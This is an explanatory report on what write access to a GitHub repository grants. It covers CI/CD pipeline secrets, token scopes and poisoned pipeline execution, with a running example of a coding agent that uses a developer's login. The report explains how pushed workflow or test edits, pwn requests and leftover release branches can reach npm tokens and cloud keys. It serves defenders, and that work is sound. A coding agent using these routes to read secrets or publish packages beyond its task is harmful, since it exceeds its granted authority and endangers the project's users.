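# What repository write access grants: pipeline secrets, package publishing and coding agents

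## How a push starts a pipeline, and what the pipeline holds

Write access to a code repository is permission to change its contents, though on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, it usually allows much more than that. Most serious projects have a pipeline, a set of automated jobs that build and test the software and often publish or deploy it (usually abbreviated CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery). Pushing new code starts these jobs, and the machines that run them often hold passwords and keys for other systems. Someone who can push can therefore often run commands on those machines, and through them use the credentials or release software in the project's name.

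Attackers use this route on a large scale. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reported in November that an attacker had used stolen accounts to run a credential stealer in at least 1,806 repositories. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the stealer spread through stolen tokens and took cloud credentials as well as pipeline secrets. GitHub had by then spent months on countermeasures. In July, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described changes to GitHub Actions, which is GitHub's pipeline service, and to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

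### Repositories, branches and forks

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. Git, the program that keeps this history, records it as a series of commits. A commit is one saved change to one or more files, with a unique 40-character ID and a note of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the project, where someone can work without disturbing the main one. Every repository has a default branch, usually named "main". A tag is a name for one particular commit, most often a version number such as v1.4.0. Unless a rule prevents it, a person with write access can move a tag to a different commit, even though tags look permanent.

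Developers normally work on a copy of the repository on their own computers. Their commits stay there until they push them, which means sending them to the copy on GitHub. They can push tags the same way. In GitHub's glossary, "write access" and "push access" are synonyms. Read access only lets its holder copy the repository, and every GitHub user has it for every public repository.

People without write access contribute through a fork, a personal copy of the repository under their own account. They push their commits to the fork and then open a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the original project. A collaborator reads it and decides whether to merge it, which applies the changes to one of the project's own branches. Teams also use pull requests between branches of a single repository, so that a colleague looks at each change before it reaches main.

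A team can make that review compulsory by protecting the branch. Under the review rule in GitHub's *About protected branches*, collaborators can change a protected branch only through a pull request approved by the required number of people with write access. The rule covers only branches whose names match it, so a team that protects only main leaves its other branches open to direct pushes. By default, the rule exempts the repository's administrators, and private repositories need a paid plan to use protected branches.

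### From a laptop to a published package

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a small JavaScript library whose pipeline runs on GitHub Actions. The repository's .github/workflows directory holds one or more files, called workflows, that define the pipeline. Each workflow lists the events that start it and the jobs to run, and each job is a series of steps. GitHub defines a step as either a script or an "action", a reusable piece of pipeline code that someone else may have written.

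The developer commits the fix on a new branch and pushes the branch. GitHub registers an event with the ID of the pushed commit and the name of the branch. It then looks in the workflows directory of that commit and starts every workflow whose trigger matches the event. GitHub's *Workflows* describes these steps in this order. The library's test workflow is triggered by a push, with no further conditions, and GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* confirms that such a workflow runs on a push to any branch.

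Each job then goes to a runner. By default, the runner is a new virtual machine that GitHub sets up, though companies can supply their own machines. The runner downloads the commit, installs the packages that the library depends on, and runs the tests. All the steps of one job run on the same machine, so later steps can use files that earlier ones left behind. The tests pass, a colleague approves the pull request, and the fix goes into main.

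At this point users still have the old version. To release the new one, a maintainer tags the merged commit v1.4.0 and pushes the tag. That push triggers a second workflow, which runs only when someone pushes a tag that looks like a version number. Its release job builds the package and uploads it to npm, which lists the package under the name and version given in the repository's package.json file.

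npm accepts the upload only from someone with the right to publish under that name, and the job proves that right with an access token. The maintainers created the token at npm earlier and stored it with GitHub as a secret, the name for a credential that GitHub keeps and hands to jobs on request. GitHub's own guide to publishing on npm uses nearly the same arrangement, with a secret called NPM_TOKEN, except that its sample workflow starts when someone publishes a release on GitHub. From the tag onwards no person did anything. A few minutes after the push, anyone who installed the library could receive code that a machine had built and published on the strength of a stored token.

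### Why the machine needs credentials

A newly created virtual machine has no saved logins, and nobody is there to type a password. A job that only compiles code and runs simple tests needs neither. If a team wants the pipeline to change something on an outside system, each run must be given a credential that the system accepts.

Pipelines often use long-lived credentials for external services, such as registry tokens and cloud credentials, according to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. A registry token lets a job publish packages. A cloud credential lets it deploy a new version of a website or service, or create the servers to run it on. Some projects add a signing key, which a job uses to mark a finished program as the project's genuine work so that users' computers will accept it. Keys and certificates often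 come as files, and GitHub explains how to convert a small file into text and store it as a secret. Even tests may need a credential, such as the password for a database they read from.

Maintainers could keep all of these on their own computers and publish by hand, as many used to, but then every maintainer who makes releases needs a copy of the token, and what users receive depends on what was on one person's laptop that day. Moving releases into a pipeline addresses both problems, but it also collects the project's most valuable credentials in one place and makes them available to an automatic process. OWASP advises treating the pipeline as a critical asset, possibly more critical than the source code that passes through it. GitHub reached a similar view in its March 2026 security roadmap, concluding from the previous year's incidents that attackers were targeting the automation as well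 as the software it builds. Short-lived credentials can now replace many of the stored ones, which shortens the time for which a stolen credential is useful, but the job still has to receive a working credential.

### Who directs the machine

Write access is risky because the repository contains the instructions run by the machine that holds the credentials. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore control what that machine does.

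When someone pushes a commit, GitHub runs the workflows as they appear in that commit. GitHub's description of the push event says this includes workflows that nobody has merged into the default branch. If a developer edits a workflow file on a side branch and pushes it, GitHub runs the edited version immediately, without review, provided the file's trigger matches. Some other events use the default branch instead. For example, a scheduled workflow runs only from there. Many tokens also need an extra permission to add or change workflow files, but a workflow usually calls other scripts in the repository, and changing those doesn't require that permission.

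GitHub's rules for handing out secrets do little to stop someone who can push. A job receives a secret only if its workflow explicitly includes it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*. This helps prevent accidents, such as a spelling check receiving the npm token. But anyone who can write the workflow can also write the line that includes the secret. According to GitHub's reference on secret types, all workflows in a repository can access its repository secrets. Stricter settings exist, but a project has to choose them.

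GitHub guards against this danger when a pull request comes from a fork. An ordinary test workflow started by the pull request may run the outsider's code, but GitHub withholds the project's secrets from the job, except for GITHUB_TOKEN, a short-lived token that it creates for each job and makes read-only in this case. If a newcomer opens the pull request on a public repository, a maintainer may also have to approve the workflow before it runs. A special trigger, pull_request_target, lets a pull request from a fork start a job that does have access to secrets. GitHub then takes the workflow from the project's default branch instead of the outsider's commit, and it warns projects not to run the outsider's code in such a job.

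An outsider may supply the commands or trigger a job that has the credentials, but is not supposed to do both at once, whereas a person with write access ordinarily can. GitHub in effect trusts everyone who can push, which is reasonable as long as all of them should be able to publish the project's software and use its cloud account. In many companies, many more people can push than should be able to do those things, because teams grant write access so that people can work on code, and the ability to publish and use the cloud account comes with it.

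The runner is an example of a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that uses its own authority to carry out someone else's wishes. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where the company's billing records were also stored. When a user named the billing file as the place to put some output, the compiler overwrote the records. In the pipeline, the runner uses the npm token or cloud key supplied by the project's owners to carry out the wishes of whoever pushed the commit.

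### The example repository

How much a push grants depends on settings, so from here on this report uses one example, a small library that an imaginary company publishes on npm. The repository belongs to the company's GitHub organization, a shared account that owns all its repositories. The library works like the one in the walk-through above, and its settings are the kind a busy team might easily end up with.

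Only an administrator can change the main branch without a colleague's approval. No rule covers the other branches or the tags. The test workflow runs on pushes to every branch, and one of its jobs receives a database password because some tests query a real database. The release workflow runs when someone pushes a version tag, and it publishes the package to npm.

Three stored credentials are within the repository's reach.

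| Credential | Where the company stores it | What normally uses it |
|---|---|---|
| npm token | Repository secret | The release workflow, to publish new versions |
| Database password | Repository secret | One job in the test workflow |
| Cloud key | Organization secret, shared with this repository and others | Deployment workflows in the company's other repositories |

An organization secret lets the company store a key once instead of many times. The library doesn't need the cloud key. It has access only because whoever set up the secret shared it widely, which is less work than listing the repositories that need it.

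An environment on GitHub is a named deployment target, such as "production", that can have its own secrets and rules for which jobs may use them. For example, a project can require a named person to approve a job before it receives the production key. The company in the example has not set up any environments, so no one has to approve a job before it receives the credentials in the table.

One of the library's developers works with a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and pushes the results. The developer never created a separate account for the agent, so it uses the developer's GitHub login and has the same access. Because GitHub lists a push under the account that made it, the agent's pushes appear in the pipeline's records under the developer's name.

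## What different write credentials allow

The coding agent in the example has all of its developer's access because it uses the developer's own login. GitHub accepts several other credentials that can push code, and some allow much less. A program's access depends on its account's role in the repository and on the credential's own permissions.

### Roles and scopes

An organization gives each member a role in each repository. GitHub's standard roles, from least to most access, are read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Someone with the write role can push to any branch or tag that no rule protects, create releases and start workflows by hand. They can also add, replace and delete the repository's secrets, but cannot view the stored values. GitHub plans to remove the ability to manage secrets from the write role.

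The credential can then narrow the role, so a developer with the write role can make a token that only reads code. Older tokens have scopes, which are broad labels such as "repo", while newer ones have permissions that each cover one kind of object. Neither can add to the account's own rights, as GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* makes clear for scopes. GitHub gives the example of a token with the scope for administering an organization, which is useless for that purpose unless the token's owner already runs the organization. A token therefore allows only what both its scopes or permissions and the account's rights allow, so a developer with the read role cannot make one that pushes code.

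The overlap covers only what the token can do directly. If a push starts a pipeline that holds secrets, the token's holder can reach more than its listed permissions suggest.

### Tokens that act for a person

A personal access token is a string that a user generates in GitHub's settings and gives to a program in place of a password. The older "classic" kind works in every repository its owner can reach, and the owner can't limit it to one. The repo scope is enough to push code, move tags, create releases, start workflows and manage repository secrets, but changing workflow files also requires the "workflow" scope. A classic token need not expire, but GitHub removes any left unused for a year.

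GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens in place of classic ones. Each token covers all or some of a single owner's repositories, and an organization can require its approval before the token can be used on its repositories. Pushing, managing secrets and changing workflow files all need different permissions. But *Fine-grained repository permissions* lists code, branches, tags and releases together under the Contents permission, so a token meant for fixing bugs on a side branch can also move a release tag unless a repository rule prevents it.

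Starting a workflow by hand normally needs the Actions permission. The repository_dispatch API call needs only the Contents permission, but it starts only workflows that list it as a trigger. Neither permission matters when a push starts the workflow.

Fine-grained tokens can last up to a year or never expire, unless the organization sets a maximum lifetime. People still use classic tokens because fine-grained ones don't work in some situations. According to GitHub, users cannot use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository if they are not a member, and outside collaborators cannot use one on an organization's repository. Many open-source contributors are in one of those positions.

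Most developers who work at a command line never create a token themselves. They log in through GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, or through a credential manager, a program that supplies Git with logins. Both use OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access in a browser. For `gh`, GitHub's *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Flow now GA* (2020) describes a login that the user completes on a separate system with a browser. GitHub then issues the tool a token with the scopes the user approved.

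Those scopes are broad. By default, gh requests repo, read access to organization membership and access to gists (shareable snippets). It adds the workflow scope if the user lets it handle Git's logins over HTTPS. Git Credential Manager, which comes with Git for Windows, requests repo, gist and workflow. An older program with a similar name didn't request the workflow scope, and Houwing's *Can't push to GitHub* describes GitHub refusing his push because it contained a new workflow. Tools have since tended to request the scope in advance, which prevents that error but means that an ordinary login can usually rewrite the pipeline.

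A user can check a token's current scopes with the command "gh auth status". GitHub's *gh-auth-refresh* (2026) shows that adding scopes requires a step in the browser, so a program that holds only the token cannot add them itself.

### Apps, keys and the job's own token

A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity on GitHub. An organization installs it on some or all of its repositories and grants it fine-grained permissions. The app then uses a private key to obtain installation tokens, which last an hour. These tokens act for the app, so their access doesn't depend on any user's role. An app can also act for a user, with an eight-hour token limited to what both the user and the app are allowed to do. That token usually comes with a refresh token, which can obtain new ones for six months. The benefit of short-lived tokens therefore depends on how well the app protects its private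 key and refresh tokens.

Avrea's *GitHub App Permissions* describes how one careful vendor uses these controls. For narrow operations, the company requests a token for a single repository with only the permissions the operation needs, and GitHub enforces those limits. Avrea also promises never to push to a customer's default branch, but no GitHub App permission can enforce this because the Contents permission doesn't distinguish between branches. A customer who wants the promise enforced has to protect the branch.

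An SSH key is a pair of files that lets a computer prove its identity without a password. It has no scopes, and GitHub warns against using a personal one in a workflow because it gives read and write access to all the user's own repositories and those the user reaches through organizations. The key works only for Git operations such as copying and pushing. It can't be used to create a release, start a workflow by hand or manage secrets, which all require GitHub's web interface or its API (the interface for programs). In the example repository, the key is still enough to publish a new version, because that only requires pushing a version tag.

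A deploy key is an SSH key that belongs to one repository. It is read-only unless an administrator chooses otherwise, doesn't expire, and keeps working after its creator loses access to the repository. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* likens a writable deploy key to an organization member with admin access. The key works only through Git, so it can't manage settings or secrets, but the comparison matters for protected branches because their rules exempt administrators by default. In the example, a writable deploy key could probably push directly to main, which the developer's own login cannot do.

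GitHub creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN for each job. It is an installation token for an app that GitHub runs itself. Organizations and repositories can make its default permissions permissive or restricted, but a workflow can request further permissions for its jobs. The token stops working when the job ends, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts six hours at most.

The table assumes that the account has the write role and that no branch or tag rule blocks the action. Where the table names a permission, the credential needs that permission at the write level.

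| Credential | Push code and move tags | Create releases | Start workflows by hand | Change workflow files | Manage repository secrets | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | With repo scope | With repo scope | With repo scope | With repo and workflow scopes | With repo scope | No expiry unless the owner sets one |
| Fine-grained token | Contents | Contents | Actions | Contents and Workflows | Secrets | Up to a year, or no expiry |
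| OAuth login (gh or a credential manager) | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Usually | Yes, by default | No expiry, unless the tool uses expiring tokens |
| GitHub App token | Contents | Contents | Actions | Contents and Workflows | Secrets | One hour for the app itself, eight for a user |
| Personal SSH key | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No expiry |
| Deploy key with write access | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No expiry |
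| GITHUB_TOKEN | Contents | Contents | Actions | No | No | Until the job ends |

Some of these credentials are hard to revoke. Anyone who finds a leaked personal or OAuth token can revoke it through GitHub's API without logging in, but GitHub notes that organization owners cannot directly see their members' classic tokens. Owners can see and revoke fine-grained tokens, but any SSH key created with a revoked token continues to work. GITHUB_TOKEN cannot be revoked manually, so during an attack owners can only turn off GitHub Actions to prevent new ones.

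### The workflow permission

GitHub treated workflow files differently from other files even before it had a separate permission for editing them. In *Unable to create/update workflow files using the API*, a developer reported that GitHub rejected every attempt by their GitHub App to create a file in the workflows directory, though the app could write to the rest of the repository. In April 2020, GitHub added a permission that allows apps to edit workflow files.

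By June 2020, personal access tokens had a scope for changing workflows, but GitHub had not applied it to existing tokens. That month, GitHub enabled the scope on all of them to avoid breaking automation that relied on them, according to its announcement, *Personal Access Tokens Workflow permission*. Owners who didn't want the scope had to turn it off themselves. A classic token from before that date that is still in use may therefore be able to change workflows even though nobody requested that permission.

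GitHub requires the `workflow` scope because, according to its documentation, workflow files can expose GITHUB_TOKEN, which may have different permissions from the token that pushed the file. Without this requirement, a program allowed only to edit code could write a workflow that gives a job permission to do something else, such as close issues or publish a package on GitHub.

GitHub (2023) later extended the check to releases. Creating a release through the API can also create a tag, and that tag can point to a commit that no existing branch or tag points to. If that commit changes a workflow file, the token now needs the workflow permission.

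GitHub documents one exception, which lets a token without the scope commit a workflow file if the same file, with the same path and contents, already exists on another branch of the repository. GitHub gives no reason, but ordinary work would be awkward without the exception, since updating a side branch from main often brings in workflow changes already made there. The scope therefore controls who can introduce new workflow text, but any token that can push can still reuse an old workflow from a forgotten branch.

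SSH keys and deploy keys appear to bypass the check on workflow files, because GitHub implements it as a token scope or permission and these keys have neither. This is an inference from how the keys work, as GitHub's page on deploy keys doesn't mention workflow files. However, developers do commonly switch to SSH when GitHub refuses a token's push. Giving a program a token without the permission achieves little if the program can also use a developer's SSH key.

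GITHUB_TOKEN, at the other extreme, cannot change workflow files under any setting. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, stefanbuck gave a job's token write access to both contents and actions, and GitHub still refused the push. The Actions permission covers running workflows, while the separate Workflows permission covers the files. According to a reply in the forum thread *Workflows vs actions*, the restriction is meant to prevent pipelines from triggering themselves in an infinite loop.

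### Events caused by GITHUB_TOKEN

Most events caused by GITHUB_TOKEN don't start new workflow runs. Otherwise, a workflow that runs on every push and itself pushes a commit would restart itself indefinitely. If a job in the example repository creates the tag v1.4.1 and pushes it with GITHUB_TOKEN, the tag appears on GitHub, but the release workflow doesn't start. The same push with a developer's login would start the workflow and publish the package.

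GitHub makes an exception for workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch, the two events meant for starting workflows on request, which always create a run. workflow_dispatch works only with workflows that list it as a trigger and whose files are on the default branch. A job with the right permission can therefore still start another workflow on purpose, so the rule does more to prevent accidents than to stop an attacker.

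Pull requests became a partial exception in June 2026. When a job uses GITHUB_TOKEN to open, reopen or update one, GitHub now prepares the usual workflow runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) presents the approval as a security measure, since the workflows may have access to sensitive information. Previously, these pull requests started no runs, so teams could accidentally merge them untested.

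Projects that want a job's actions to start further workflows automatically can give the job a GitHub App token or a personal access token, since the rule against this doesn't apply to either. GitHub documents both options, and both involve storing a credential as a secret that pipeline jobs can read, either the app's private key or the personal token. A classic personal token may work in every repository its owner can reach.

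### Expiring logins for the command line

The GitHub command-line tool, gh, has usually logged in with a long-lived token kept on the developer's disk or in the operating system's password store. GitHub began to change this in August 2026 by letting OAuth apps issue access tokens that last eight hours, each with a refresh token valid for six months (GitHub, 2026). This is the default for newly registered apps, but existing apps have to opt in.

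GitHub CLI added expiring tokens in version 2.103.0 on October 21, but only as an opt-in preview, so users who do nothing still get a token that doesn't expire. The release notes, which Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, describe an option for a single login and a setting for all future logins. A version released two days later added a hint about the option for users who haven't set a preference. Griffiths (2026), a developer advocate at GitHub, listed the feature as a public preview later that month.

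An expiring token helps most when an attacker finds only the access token, for example in a log file or a script's saved output, because it will usually have expired by the next day. It helps less against malware on the developer's computer, because gh stores the refresh token alongside the access token, and an attacker who copies both can obtain new access tokens. gh also doesn't refresh a token that a script supplies through an environment variable, which is a common way to give credentials to automated programs.

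The developer in the example logged in before October and has not opted in. The agent therefore uses a token that has the repo and workflow scopes, has no expiry date, and works in every repository where the developer can push.

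## How pushed changes run on the build machine

The agent in the example can run commands on the runner by pushing an edit either to a workflow file or to something a workflow runs, such as a test or a build script. Security researchers call the first direct poisoned pipeline execution and the second indirect poisoned pipeline execution.

The name "poisoned pipeline execution" comes from Cider Security, a start-up that Palo Alto Networks later bought. Omer Gil, Cider's head of research, described the idea in a February 2022 blog post, which PortSwigger covered in *Attack vector abuses permissions to force CI pipelines to execute arbitrary commands*. Gil and Cider's co-founder Daniel Krivelevich then founded an OWASP project to list the ten main security risks of CI/CD. The stable version of the list came out that October and included poisoned pipeline execution as its fourth entry. In May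 2025, the non-profit MITRE added *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) to its widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry also describes a "public" form, in which an outsider with no write access gets code to run by opening a pull request.

### Editing the workflow file

The direct route requires the pipeline's definition to be in the same repository as the code. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023) explains that whoever writes the code then also controls the build definition. GitHub Actions works this way. When someone pushes a commit, it uses the workflow files in that commit.

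Whoever edits the workflow file decides nearly everything about the run, including which event starts it, which commands it runs and which secrets it requests. They can also raise the permissions of the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. In its guidance on compromised runners, GitHub treats the token as equivalent to a user with write access, because any such user can obtain it by editing a workflow. The token by itself adds little to the access the pusher already had, but the stored secrets can give access to systems outside GitHub.

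The machine a job runs on can matter as much as the secrets the job requests. In one Palo Alto Networks example using the pipeline server Jenkins, a job normally runs in a small container with only build tools. An attacker edits the pipeline file so that the job runs on a cloud server instead. The cloud provider gives that server its own identity, with permission to read the company's stored secrets, so the job can read them without requesting any credential from Jenkins.

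In the example repository, a changed workflow on a side branch could request the npm token, the database password and the cloud key, even though none of the library's own workflows has ever used the cloud key. By default, every user with write access can start workflows, but GitHub now has a preview feature that lets administrators restrict who can.

### Editing what the workflow runs

Most workflows are short because they mainly call code stored outside the workflow file. One line in the example's test workflow starts the tests on the runner, and the tests are ordinary code in the same repository. If someone changes a test, the runner runs the changed version even though the workflow file is unchanged.

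Many other files have the same effect. Palo Alto Networks lists build scripts, makefiles (lists of build commands) and the settings files of linters (programs that check code for mistakes). Some linters can run outside code that their settings file points to. A dependency list also works, because the tests load the packages it names and some packages run a script when the runner installs them. MITRE records that APT38, a North Korean hacking group, poisoned npm packages so that installing them ran code on developers' machines and in pipelines.

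Palo Alto Networks considers it daunting to protect every file that a team's workflows run, and doubts that doing so would be enough, because each file may refer to another. In the example, the tests import the library's own source code, so the team would also have to protect files that developers change every day.

A command that appears only to read can still run a pusher's code. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems from text files, has a "plan" command that previews changes and an "apply" command that makes them. Terraform communicates with cloud providers through plug-ins, and the code being previewed can specify a plug-in that runs commands on the machine. Teams often run plan on unreviewed code because a preview seems harmless. Palo Alto Networks found that teams commonly give both commands the same credentials, so the preview job may be able to change the live system.

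The indirect route limits the pusher to secrets that existing jobs already receive, because the pusher cannot add a request for another one. According to Palo Alto Networks, the job must normally have loaded a credential before it reaches the altered step, though it notes that an attacker may have other options. This limit is also weaker on machines that a company runs itself and reuses, because code from one job may be able to interfere with later ones.

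### What remains open without the workflow permission

A token without the workflow permission leaves only the indirect route open. The table compares tokens with and without it in the example repository.

| Credential | Token that can change workflows | Token that can change only other files |
|---|---|---|
| npm token | Yes, from any branch | Yes, by pushing a version tag, which starts the release job |
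| Database password | Yes, from any branch | Yes, through the test job that receives it |
| Cloud key | Yes, from any branch | No, because no workflow in the repository requests it |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | With any permissions a workflow can request | With the permissions the existing job has |

Withholding the permission protects the cloud key, but the holder can still publish the package. The release job builds whatever commit the version tag points to, using that commit's build script, and no rule in the example restricts tags. The benefit of withholding the permission therefore depends on which credentials a team's existing jobs have and who can start those jobs.

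Those existing jobs include the ones on old branches. Many projects keep a branch for each released version, and each branch has its own copy of the workflows. Suppose the company once deployed from this repository and has since removed the deployment workflow from main. If an old release branch still contains that workflow with a matching trigger, a push to the branch can start it, and the job will receive the cloud key. The token holder only has to change a script that the workflow runs.

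Old copies of vulnerable workflows are common on release branches. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the zizmor scanner to find 69,865 commits that had fixed a weakness in a workflow on the default branch. In June 2026 they checked the release branches of the 24,238 projects in their study. Of 474,490 branches, 47.3% still had the weakness, as did 74.0% of the branches that contained the workflow. Fixes that maintainers deliberately carried over had a median delay of 243 days.

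Most of these weaknesses do not by themselves expose a secret to someone who can push. For example, workflows commonly refer to outside code by a tag that the code's owner can move. But one of the scanner's rules flags workflows that pass all their secrets to another workflow, and 92.9% of the relevant branches still broke that rule after the fix on the default branch. So an old branch can pass on secrets that the current workflow withholds.

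### Why review on the main branch comes too late

The example company requires a colleague's approval before any change reaches main. However, the test workflow starts when a developer pushes a side branch, before they open a pull request for a colleague to review. By the time the reviewer sees a suspicious test, the runner has already run it with access to the database password.

Tests run before review because reviewers want to know whether a change passes before they spend time on it. Palo Alto Networks says that any pipeline that runs on pull requests or on pushes to arbitrary branches handles unreviewed code by design.

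A team can set a workflow to run only on pushes to main. This works fairly well against the indirect route, because a changed script on a side branch does not run until someone has approved it. It does not stop the direct route, because the restriction is a line in the workflow file and the pusher can delete that line on the side branch. The restriction also has to cover every trigger. If people can start a workflow by hand, it will run on whichever branch they choose, using that branch's version of the workflow file.

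Requiring tests to pass before a merge adds less protection than it seems to, because the pusher can change the tests, and code inside a job may be able to falsify the result more directly. *Continuous Intrusion* (Gu, Ying et al., 2023) examined seven pipeline systems, including GitHub Actions, GitLab and Jenkins. In all seven, code running in a job could report success to the system before the real result arrived. The study also found required checks in 83,047 of the 669,070 GitHub Actions repositories it had collected in November 2022.

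### A branch in the repository and a pull request from a fork

When a developer with write access pushes a changed test to a branch of the example repository, GitHub gives the test job the database password, but an ordinary test job does not receive the password when a stranger proposes the same change from a fork.

| What starts the run | Where the workflow file comes from | Stored secrets available |
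|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch in the repository | The pushed commit | Yes |
| Pull request from a branch in the repository | A trial merge of that branch with its target | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork | A trial merge of the fork's branch with its target | Normally none |
| The pull_request_target trigger, even for a fork | The default branch | Yes |

A fork's author can therefore edit the workflow, and GitHub may run the edited version, but the job usually has nothing valuable to steal.

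GitHub trusts accounts that can push, but it makes an exception for Dependabot, its bot for proposing dependency updates. Dependabot's pull requests may bring in new outside code, and GitHub restricts the workflows they trigger as if the pull requests came from a fork. It does not apply these restrictions to a coding agent that uses a developer's login.

Monitoring may also miss pushed changes. MITRE's detection advice focuses on unusual runs that come from forks, combined with suspicious pull request text and risky triggers or heavy use of secrets. A push made with a stolen developer login doesn't come from a fork. If an attacker pushes with a deploy key, GitHub's records name the administrator who verified the key.

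### How pull_request_target blurs the line

Maintainers may want to label new pull requests automatically or post a comment welcoming a newcomer, but a fork's pull request gets a read-only token, which can't do either. The pull_request_target trigger is meant for such jobs and can give them secrets and a token with write access, while still using the maintainers' own workflow.

This is safe as long as the job only handles information about the pull request. It becomes unsafe when a maintainer adds a step that downloads the stranger's code and tests it. The stranger still cannot edit the workflow but can edit the tests, which the job runs with the project's credentials. Anyone on the internet can then use the indirect route. Security researchers call this attack a "pwn request". According to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026),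 attackers used one against Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, in the s1ngularity campaign.

GitHub has restricted the `pull_request_target` trigger twice. The trigger used to run the workflow from whichever branch the pull request targeted, so an outsider could pick an old branch with a flawed workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on main. GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that from December 8 the workflow would always come from the default branch. Outsiders can therefore no longer use this trigger to exploit the leftover workflows that Ma and colleagues counted, though someone with write access can still push to those branches.

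The other change is to "checkout", the action that most workflows use to download code. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version that blocks the download of a fork's pull request in a pull_request_target job, and it planned to add the same check to older supported versions in July. Projects whose workflows specify an exact older version have to upgrade it themselves. The check misses some cases, such as a script that downloads the same code directly with Git, and projects can turn it off. It doesn't apply to pull requests from the repository's own branches.

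The workflow_run trigger raises a similar problem. It starts one workflow when another has been requested or has finished, and the later workflow can use secrets even if the earlier one could not. A project might test a fork's code in a workflow without secrets, then publish the results in a second workflow that has them. The secrets are no longer protected if the second workflow runs code supplied by the fork's author, or uses their files without checking them.

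### GitLab, Jenkins, Azure Pipelines and CircleCI

Other pipeline systems usually keep the pipeline definition in the repository too, so anyone who can push can often change the definition. They differ more in how they provide credentials.

| System | Where the pipeline definition is | Which jobs receive stored credentials |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Files in .github/workflows | Jobs whose workflow requests them |
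| GitLab | .gitlab-ci.yml, or a file elsewhere if the project chooses | By default all jobs, but protected variables go only to pipelines on protected branches and tags |
| Jenkins | A Jenkinsfile in the repository, or settings in Jenkins itself | Jobs whose pipeline requests them; "global" credentials are open to every pipeline on the server |
| Azure Pipelines | A YAML file in the repository, or the web interface for older "classic" pipelines | Jobs whose pipeline passes secret variables to their steps |
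| CircleCI | .circleci/config.yml | All jobs for project variables; for shared "contexts", only jobs that request them |

These differences matter most for the indirect route. On GitHub, a changed test in a job that requests no secrets can reach only GITHUB_TOKEN, while on CircleCI the same test can read every variable stored for the project. GitLab also gives project variables to every job by default, so its protected setting matters more.

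Suppose the example company moved to GitLab, marked the npm token as a protected variable, and protected both main and the version tags. A developer could still push a side branch with a rewritten pipeline file or a changed test, and GitLab would run it, but the job would not receive the npm token. GitLab decides whether to provide the token based on the branch or tag, which the developer cannot change by editing files. Anyone allowed to push to main or create a version tag could still reach the token.

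The database password is harder to protect. The company wants its database tests to run on every side branch, and limiting the password to protected branches would stop those tests. The company would have to give the tests a database that contains nothing valuable, or run them only after review.

Jenkins and classic Azure pipelines can keep the pipeline definition outside the repository, so someone who can only push code cannot edit it. A company can achieve much the same by keeping the pipeline file in a separate repository that few people can change. In all these arrangements, a developer can still run commands on the build machine if the pipeline runs scripts or tests from the code they pushed.

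A job's access to the code host also varies. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues found in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022) that GitHub's pipelines could write to the repository by default, while GitLab's could not unless developers supplied a key. Gu and colleagues found a more serious problem in Jenkins, which gave jobs an overly powerful token for downloading code from certain code hosts. A collaborator on one repository could steal that token during a job and use it on other repositories the owner could access.

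### How many repositories are exposed

Koishybayev and colleagues analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public GitHub repositories. They reported that 23.7% could start from a pull request and used code from the repository, so an outsider might run commands through them. The paper's introduction gives a different count of such workflows, 146,803, or about a third. Both figures concern runs of outsiders' code, and GitHub normally withholds secrets from those runs. Koishybayev and colleagues count people with write permission as authorized users, so they do not measure that access as an exposure.

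Huang and Lin make a similar assumption in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*. They give workflows triggered by a push the lowest of three scores for ease of attack, because the attacker needs access that an owner has granted. They also compared the same 18,938 workflows in 2022 and 2024. The share that set no permissions for GITHUB_TOKEN fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Those workflows use the repository's default, which may be read-only, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs have write access.

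Gu and colleagues consider several attackers, including a collaborator who can push code but has no authority over settings or releases. They collected about 1.69 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket in November 2022. In 2,472 GitHub repositories that used their own runners, they found 8,464 secrets at risk because a job's code could take over the runner and receive the secrets of later jobs. They inferred this risk from public pipeline files and, for ethical reasons, did not obtain or test the secrets.

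None of these studies counts the repositories where an ordinary push can reach a valuable secret. Public workflow files show which secrets a job requests, but outsiders cannot see the organization secrets that a repository could request but doesn't, such as the cloud key in the example. They usually cannot see who has write access either, and they cannot see private repositories at all. A company's administrators can check all of this for its own repositories, because they can see the secrets, the workflows and who can push.

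## How running code reads secrets, and how often it has been done

GitHub's settings page doesn't show the value of a stored secret, even to someone who is allowed to replace it. But a job that uses the secret needs the real value, so GitHub gives the job a readable copy. Any code running in the job can send that copy elsewhere.

In the conference talk *Not So Secret*, Alavidze (2025) demonstrated this live and showed that branch protection rules don't prevent it. Attackers have used stolen accounts to do the same in thousands of repositories.

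### Organization, repository and environment secrets

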